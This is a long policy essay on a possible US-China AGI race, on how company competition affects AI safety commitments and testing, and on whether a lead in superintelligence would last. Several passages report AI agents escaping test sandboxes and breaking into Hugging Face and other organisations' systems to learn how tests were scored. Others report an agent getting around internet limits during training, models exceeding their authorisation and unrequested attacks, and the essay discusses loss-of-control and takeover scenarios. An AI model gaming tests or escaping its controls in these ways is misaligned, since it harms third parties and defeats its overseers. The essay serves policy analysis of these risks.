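The study can show that American companies would have promoted the idea of a race whether or not China was racing, which is a reason to give their warnings less weight. Its biggest limitation is that it examines Washington, while determining whether China is racing requires evidence about decisions in Beijing.

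### How a mistaken belief can start a race

The Cairo Review's essay calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. To see how this could work, suppose that America would like both countries to hold back but would hate to be the only one holding back. In this example with invented numbers, the values are America's:

| America's choice | If China holds back | If China races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
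| Race | 7 | 4 |

America should race if it thinks China is more than about 43% likely to be racing. Suppose its initial estimate is 30%, so it holds back. Then it receives a report that China has begun a secret AGI project. American analysts think such a report would be 90% likely if China were racing and 30% likely if it weren't, so they raise their estimate to 56%, and America starts to race.

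But suppose companies and contractors repeat every rumour about China, so that such a report is really 60% likely to appear even when China isn't racing. The analysts' estimate should then have risen only to 39%, and America should have kept holding back. The lobbying that Transformer describes could do damage in this way even if every lobbyist was sincere.

If China has the same preferences, it will answer an American race by racing too. The report was false when it arrived but has now come true, and the analysts will probably conclude they were right all along.

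A false report about China can cause a race only if both countries prefer mutual restraint to racing. If America would race whatever China did, as many supporters of an American lead recommend, the report wouldn't change what America does. China might still race because America does, but America's mistake about China wouldn't be the cause.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior officials advising the president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed the threshold to AGI and asked the government for help.

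Participants often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some of their ideas would give companies access to classified data. Beyond that, those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

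We can't infer anything about China's real intentions from this, because the Chinese project was part of the script. Participants in a role-play also don't have to live with the consequences of their advice. And there were only six runs. Even if all six groups had made the same choice, a choice that groups make only 60% of the time would produce that result in about 5% of such sets of six.

Still, the exercise shows how much can depend on one report. The participants recognized this and wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims about AI, both China's implied claim that it could build AGI in a year and the American company's claim to have built it already.

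### What the two governments have agreed

Direct talks could correct some of these mistakes. On 20 September 2026 Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI. Bessent wanted a shared understanding of risks such as runaway agents and hackers who work for no government, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue and as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

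Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington that Friday. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said in November. The texts are otherwise nearly identical. Both describe talks about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, so the different names don't mean the two sides plan to discuss different things. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

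The incident channel could help each government tell runaway AI agents from a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it's unclear how either government would currently reassure the other. But the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each would also first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents.

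Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent went further, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting contains this. China's own account mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also describes a narrower agreement from November 2024 between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

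Officials were to hold the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, but it is unconfirmed whether they did. The presidents discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen, but the two governments had promised a separate meeting between officials. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so a trade dispute may end it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

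We can't tell from this whether the governments are racing to AGI. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. Bessent says the military understanding doesn't affect the competition, and he still wants American companies to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

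### What would settle the question

What each government gives up is a better guide to its goal than what it says, because a government can hide a race or claim to be in one when it isn't. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, and China doesn't have enough of them to do as much of both as it would like. If Beijing moved most Chinese companies' chips into one training project and let its adoption targets slip, that would be strong evidence that it was racing to AGI. If it left the chips with companies that serve factories and hospitals, it would probably be pursuing the goals in its published plans.

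Other signs would help but are easier to misread. China might buy every H200 it could get, gather its best researchers at a secure site, or stop its companies from publishing their models, though a company might also stop publishing just to make more money. In America, the clearest signs would be the government merging the leading companies' computing power into a single project or banning all sales of advanced chips to China.

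Governments could also test each other's goals by offering to limit training. China might accept a limit just to stop the United States from getting further ahead, so acceptance alone would prove little. It would be stronger evidence if China also let inspectors into its largest data centres, where a secret AGI project would be hard to hide. A refusal to allow inspections would be harder to interpret, since neither country likes to show its rival what its computers are doing.

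## Whether competition between companies makes AI less safe

AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investors whether or not their governments are racing. If this competition makes AI less safe, we would expect companies to weaken their safety promises when rivals advance, spend less time on testing, and release models with known faults. There are examples of all three, but companies have also stopped work when rivals were close behind.

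Such examples don't prove that competition was the cause, because a company without rivals can also be careless or impatient. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI mainly because it could replace workers, in a world economy worth about $100 trillion. A monopolist that expected to earn $1 trillion a year from replacing workers would lose $1 trillion by waiting a year. We therefore have to ask in each case whether the company would have acted differently without rivals.

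### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competitors can copy each other's caution as well as their haste. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause if a model was about to reach a certain level of dangerous capability before the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

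In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, says that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

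Anthropic's new promises depend on what its rivals do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
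| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The table leaves out the case in which Anthropic has close rivals and at least one is careless. A race is most dangerous in that case, yet Anthropic does not promise to delay. The first row may seldom apply, since by early 2026 the best American company seemed to be only about two months ahead. Anthropic has softened its position a little. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version it says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

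Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) says it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND says the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible".

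Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says it was mainly meant to fix design flaws. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year. One flaw was that requiring a company to pause when it declares a model dangerous gives it a reason not to make that declaration.

But these other reasons don't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the promise. The old policy required it to pause, perhaps for years, if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Karnofsky opposes such a pause because other companies would carry on, and because governments might dismiss it as a false alarm. A company with no rivals could have waited for better security. So competition helps explain why Anthropic wouldn't accept a long pause, but not why the thresholds were hard to measure.

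This is some of the best evidence that competition weakens promises, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wants the revenue. The announcement also came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who said the timing was unrelated.

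An earlier change is harder to interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for dangerous models didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. It first applied the standard that same month. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, criticised the company. Anthropic said that insiders had little effect on the particular risks the standard covered. Karnofsky adds that protection against the most sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. But Anthropic partly controlled that time, because it chose when to release the model. It may have been worried about rivals or just wanted to start selling.

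### What the critics say

In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim objects that Anthropic says it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it means it will not. He's right about the wording, since nothing prevents a company from stopping its own training runs. Kaplan replied that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would have no real credibility when talking about risks.

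Hashim accepts that Anthropic adds little danger by releasing a model if a rival is releasing an equally dangerous one. This is true of misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model, but less true of loss of control, because each company that builds a dangerous model adds another that could escape. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. That chance falls to 7.8% if one company drops out, but it remains 9.6% if each company stays in because the others do.

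Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first, but they point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. They would rather a company admit what it won't do than maintain a promise it would break. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more concerned with whether Anthropic broke its word, and so whether people should trust its next promise.

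Anthropic will replace the old commitment with a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund welcome this but note that the company still mostly evaluates itself. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

The old policy did some good before it became too burdensome. Karnofsky credits it with getting many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on protections against people who try to trick Claude into helping with biological or chemical weapons. He thinks those protections would have been weaker without something like it. That suggests voluntary promises can work when keeping them takes some effort and annoys some customers but doesn't make a company fall behind its competitors.

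### When a rival goes first

Other companies also allow themselves to change their safety rules in response to rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last.

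Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect, though less directly. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic attacks. A model would no longer meet that condition if a rival had already released one that enabled the same attack. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its own use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

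In each case, one careless company could give the others a reason to lower their standards. Anthropic's new policy has the same weakness, but it commits the company to copy a rival's better safeguards when doing so takes few enough resources.

### Testing and known faults

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. One person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors for the shorter tests, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. A shorter test is not necessarily worse, because automated tests can do in an hour what once took a week. But automated tests are better at finding faults that someone has already thought of than at finding new ones.

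The Washington Post had similarly reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that OpenAI was thinking about Google, but doesn't prove that the company would otherwise have tested for longer.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days and admitted the release was a mistake. Competition for users can reward a fault like flattery, at least until customers notice it, but a company could make this mistake without any pressure to beat a rival's launch.

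The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is harder to judge. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The institute's results came out weeks after the release began, so they don't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. If OpenAI did know, it relied on its filters to make up for the model's greater tendency to carry out unrequested attacks. That may be safe enough while the filters work, but customers have little protection when the filters fail.

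### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

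OpenAI says the models had no malicious intent when they broke into a real company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the break-in was an attempt to do well on the test.

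The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails the company already uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

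Haste, carelessness, or too much confidence that the test environment was sealed could each explain why OpenAI missed the warnings. Even a company without rivals would have to reduce some safeguards to learn how well a model can hack, because otherwise the test would partly measure the safeguards. The incident is poor evidence that competition leads companies to test less, because the break-in happened during a test of dangerous abilities, and a company that skipped such tests would have avoided it.

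To blame competition, we'd need evidence about decisions inside OpenAI. For example, an employee might have asked for more monitoring before the tests, and a manager might have refused because a rival was about to launch a model. The outside investigators weren't in a good position to find such evidence. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out most of the two months when OpenAI could have acted on the warnings, so for that period the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

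Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests going back to April, and that harmful software from one of them had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. This seems like an ordinary error, and people make more errors of this kind when they are in a hurry.

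METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents don't show whether competition is to blame, because the companies have similar technology as well as similar competitors, and every major company is in the race, which leaves none for comparison. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. It mainly wants to know what drives the models to misbehave and how training produced those motives. If investigators could also interview managers and read their messages, they might find out how much competition contributed to the incidents.

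### When companies stopped

In February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By the end of August, two companies had paused some of their work without being forced to.

OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The company promised to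 resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Rivals continued to launch models that month, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though at first only for selected users.

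OpenAI paused for two weeks more than once, even though a pause that long uses up about a quarter of a two-month lead. This is strong evidence that a company can stop despite competition. Competition also didn't make OpenAI release a model that had failed its tests.

The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a long time, or would stop before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI paused after embarrassing incidents, and by September a senator was investigating the company. It also had a commercial reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would notice an agent exceeding its instructions. That reason wouldn't apply to a model used only inside the company. The pauses in August lasted weeks, while the one Anthropic refused to promise might have lasted years.

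Companies sometimes limit a model's release before any accident has happened. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave its powerful hacking model, Mythos, only to selected organisations, including more than 50 that run or build important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5 first to people who defend critical computer systems. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks Glasswing was really a threat to Anthropic's rivals, because it showed major customers how powerful the model was. It may have been both a precaution and an advertisement. If caution impresses customers, competition will encourage companies to take some precautions.

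### How rivalry between states affects companies

Ferguson compares the leading AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a large new market that nobody regulates. He thinks less competition between America and China would reduce the companies' need to behave like this. He barely develops the argument, but his paper contains evidence for one part of it, that fear of China makes the American government reluctant to regulate.

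In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to prevent state laws from hindering America's "global AI dominance". In May, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, asking some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. Without binding rules, a company that is careful about safety has to worry about less careful competitors in America as well as in China.

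The industry still encourages this fear. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China get ahead. Better relations with China would make that argument less persuasive. But American companies would still have reasons to hurry, because they would be competing for the same customers.

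Ferguson wants a binding agreement between companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. This could remove the pressure to meet a launch date. The agreement wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never on sale. Companies could also keep racing in private. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may need the government's permission to avoid breaking antitrust law.

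### What could change the incentives

In the earlier example of two racing companies, a company with a hasty rival gains 24.1 by being hasty too. If regulators always detected haste, a penalty slightly larger than that would make care the better choice for both companies. If they detected it only half the time, the penalty would have to be above 48. Inspections and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, and a law with neither won't change much.

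Liability penalizes a company after something goes wrong, so a company that had to pay for its agents' break-ins would have more reason to monitor its tests. But a company can take a 1% risk of an accident fifty times and still have about a 61% chance of never causing one, so it may never have to pay. Courts may also compare its precautions with those of other companies, which doesn't help much if the whole industry is rushing.

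The EU can act before an accident. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable general models, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, whose revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $600 million. In July 2026 the EU delayed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general models mainly apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they might not cover a research model that a company never releases.

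American states have concentrated on transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California also requires regular reports on risks from models that companies use internally, which is useful after the Hugging Face incident. Companies there must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If a state required independent audits, it would be much easier to detect when companies rush, but the White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all.

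Enforcing companies' promises can also lead them to promise less. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its published framework, so a company has a reason to include only commitments it is sure to keep. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, while the more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary. Regulators could avoid this problem by setting minimum standards, but they would then face the same uncertainty about dangerous capabilities that Anthropic did.

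On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the risks. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall on what has made industry self-regulation work in America: independent experts, consequences for companies that stay out, enough participants, and regulators, insurers or courts that help enforce the experts' judgements. Most of the leading American developers have joined the accord, and it provides for auditors, but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute,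 but a government regulator could also shut down their reactors.

The auditors could still be useful if companies let them see how managers make decisions, as well as test results. They could then check whether a company had ignored a warning because a competitor was about to release a product. If they were also free to publish their findings, a company that took such a risk would at least have to explain itself to its customers and investors.

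## What the first to build superintelligence would gain

Companies and governments take risks to build superintelligence first because they think the prize is enormous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it before anyone else brings a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world), that a country's safety depends on who gets this advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

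The winner would get this prize only if it could control its AI and if its lead lasted long enough to use. Even if the winner were a country such as America, particular people in a company or government would have to instruct the superintelligence, so it also matters who they are.

### Whether the winner would be in control

Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, sometimes called the entente strategy, assumes that the coalition would control the superintelligence it built. Some critics say the plan would start a suicide race. If nobody can control superintelligence, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. The critics expect this outcome because they think developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Aguirre objects to racing for much the same reason. *Superintelligence and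 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country with superintelligence could place itself above all other states, a position no authority holds today, but that an AI that escaped could take that position instead.

The critics also doubt that any company has a secret solution, because a company that had one should want its rivals to use it. Losing the race would be better than a global catastrophe. This is a good argument about a method that only makes AI safer. But a method that makes AI follow instructions better also makes it more useful, so a company might keep it secret to protect its sales.

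The best reply is that alignment research depends on progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why this might be so. Researchers may need strong systems to study, because they can't be sure that what they learn from weak ones will apply. More capable AI could also do much of the alignment research itself. If so, slowing AI down would slow alignment down too. Researchers also need only one alignment method that works well enough.

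This is a reason not to stop too early, but not much of a reason to hurry. Researchers who get a more capable system still need time to study it before the next one arrives, and a race reduces that time. Companies in a race are also tempted to spend their compute on things other than this research. OpenAI promised the team responsible for building an automated alignment researcher a fifth of the computing power it had secured. According to press reports, the team never got it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

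The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked, in order to do well on a test, which suggests that alignment is not keeping up. But METR could later work out from the agents' reasoning what they were probably trying to do, and OpenAI's own tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority before any customer had it. Developers can still notice bad behaviour in AI at this level. They have much less evidence about AI that understands how they monitor it and is good at hiding its reasoning.

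Controlling the first superintelligence might not be enough either, because its owner would build others. If each new generation carried an independent 2% risk of losing control, the risk over ten generations would be about 18%.

How much someone fears a Chinese victory should also depend on how hard they think alignment is. China can use superintelligence to dominate the world only if it can control the AI. Suppose a Chinese government that kept control would have an 80% chance of creating a lasting dictatorship. If it has a 90% chance of keeping control, the chance of a dictatorship after a Chinese win is 72%. If it has a 10% chance of keeping control, the chance of a dictatorship is 8%, and the main danger is the AI. People who want to race and people who want to stop may therefore share the same view of the Chinese government but disagree about how hard alignment is.

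### How a lead of months could become decisive

Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine as the view that an intelligence explosion could make even a small lead impossible to overcome.

The same lead in time can become more valuable as AI progress speeds up. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a rival two months behind is nearly nine years of progress behind. If the rival follows the same path, however, it will reach the leader's present level in two months. The leader's advantage would therefore be huge, but each advance would give it an edge for only about two months, so it would have to use that edge quickly or keep moving ahead.

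A two-month lead might be long enough to break into a rival's data centres, but it is very little time to build factories or train an army. Situational Awareness predicts both superhuman hacking and economic growth of perhaps tens of percent a year, but the growth would take much longer to matter. If two economies started at the same size, and the leader's grew by 30% a year while its rival's grew by 5%, the leader's would be about 8.5 times as large after ten years. A rival only months behind would probably have started its own boom long before then.

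AI research may also speed up less than these examples suggest, because AI speeds up some parts of it more than others. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that ten times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole is only about 1.6 times faster. The slow parts might include waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than software releases, which fits this pattern, though they studied ordinary programming. Amodei's statement that recursive self-improvement is starting means that AI helps to build AI, but it doesn't specify how much sooner the next model will arrive.

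So far, leading models have not kept their lead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place on its index of AI capability for about a year after the model's release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

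This counts against the idea that today's leader is already extending its lead. If AI helped the leading company's research much more than its rivals', we would expect leads to get longer. But the figures track models rather than companies, so some of the 17 changes may be a company replacing its own best model. A company could also have a better model that it hasn't released. And if every company's research sped up together, the lead might keep changing until one company found a way to keep its gains to itself.

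The American lead over China has been steadier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed seven months later on average.

### When a lead would last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after one economy gets a temporary lead in AGI. The leader and the follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI is easier to put to use, using it shows how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and catches up on hardware. The gap closes or grows depending on which forces are stronger.

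Sytsma, who works at RAND, ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, because nobody knows the real ones. These are the results after 20 years when investment adjusts quickly:

| Length of the initial advantage | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs in which the leader gets 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
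| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

In the remaining runs the gap grows slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher. With a hundredfold gap, by contrast, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's entire economy produces in ten years.

An advantage that lasts eight times as long raises the chance of a hundredfold gap by only about a third. It matters much more whether better AI makes the leader's AI improve faster than the follower's. Sytsma counts this as an intelligence explosion, and 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap included one. In nearly all of the other 4%, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

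These percentages depend heavily on the ranges and are not forecasts. The strength of the self-improvement effect was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs had one by design. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed to itself. At 0.5, if we ignore the rest of the model, a leader whose AI is 20% better than its rival's would have AI about nine times better after five years. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the extra speed, the value would be about 0.1, and its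 AI would be about 35% better. At −0.15, the follower would be catching up, and the lead would shrink to 9%. Preventing theft and distillation might therefore prolong a lead more than starting a few months earlier.

The follower can also act against the leader, for example by restricting its access to chips and infrastructure. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower does this once the leader has five times the follower's income. Without an intelligence explosion, moderate restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases. With one, moderate restrictions prevented it in only 6% of cases and strong restrictions in only 12%, though acting earlier helped. A country that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act against its rival early, perhaps before it can tell whether an explosion is happening.

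Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. The model also leaves out alliances, which a frightened follower would look for. It measures income, but a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still deter the leader.

### What happens after first place

The former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team who asked what would follow an American win thinks this competition doesn't end when one country comes first. Suppose America builds AI that can disable China's nuclear command system 90% of the time, and a year later China builds AI that can disable America's 10% of the time. America is still far ahead, but it is in more danger than before either country had such AI.

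To be safe, America would need China to stop before reaching that level, and would need to be able to verify that it had. If China kept going in secret, it might eventually overtake America, or lose control of its own AI in the hurry to catch up. Persuading China to stop might take a dominant lead, which America can't count on having. China would want the same assurance about American AI. If the two countries had a reliable way to check on each other, they could use it to avoid the race as well as to end it.

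CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* looks at how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. A country might build AGI first and still lose influence. For example, it could frighten its allies into working with its rival, or mishandle unemployment at home while the rival put slightly weaker AI to better use.

Countries outside the race have more reason to worry that the gap will last. In *The AI Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that if frontier AI keeps needing enormous amounts of energy, computing power and money, and can improve itself rapidly, the middle powers will never catch up. An early lead over countries like Brazil or France could therefore be permanent, even if China later closed the gap.

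### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of the case for racing but argues that they make a race self-defeating. These premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival.

The advantage has to arrive suddenly, they say, because rivals could match a gradual one. It also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker country could still threaten to retaliate. From this they derive three dangers:

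- War: as in the argument for MAIM, a rival might attack the project before it is finished, hoping that a limited attack wouldn't lead to nuclear retaliation.
- Loss of control: AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its maker's. If its abilities grow suddenly, researchers have very little time to find new ways of controlling it.
- The end of democracy: the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

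The argument about war is the most detailed. America could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and researchers, and spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project. China might also hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that America had no lead to use for safety work. If China can steal the research, America loses its lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly went to war with the leader.

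An opponent could argue that states don't care mainly about survival, and that a government might accept some danger to gain wealth, cures for diseases or the power to spread its values. But an American government that said this would confirm China's fear that America wants to dominate it, which makes war more likely.

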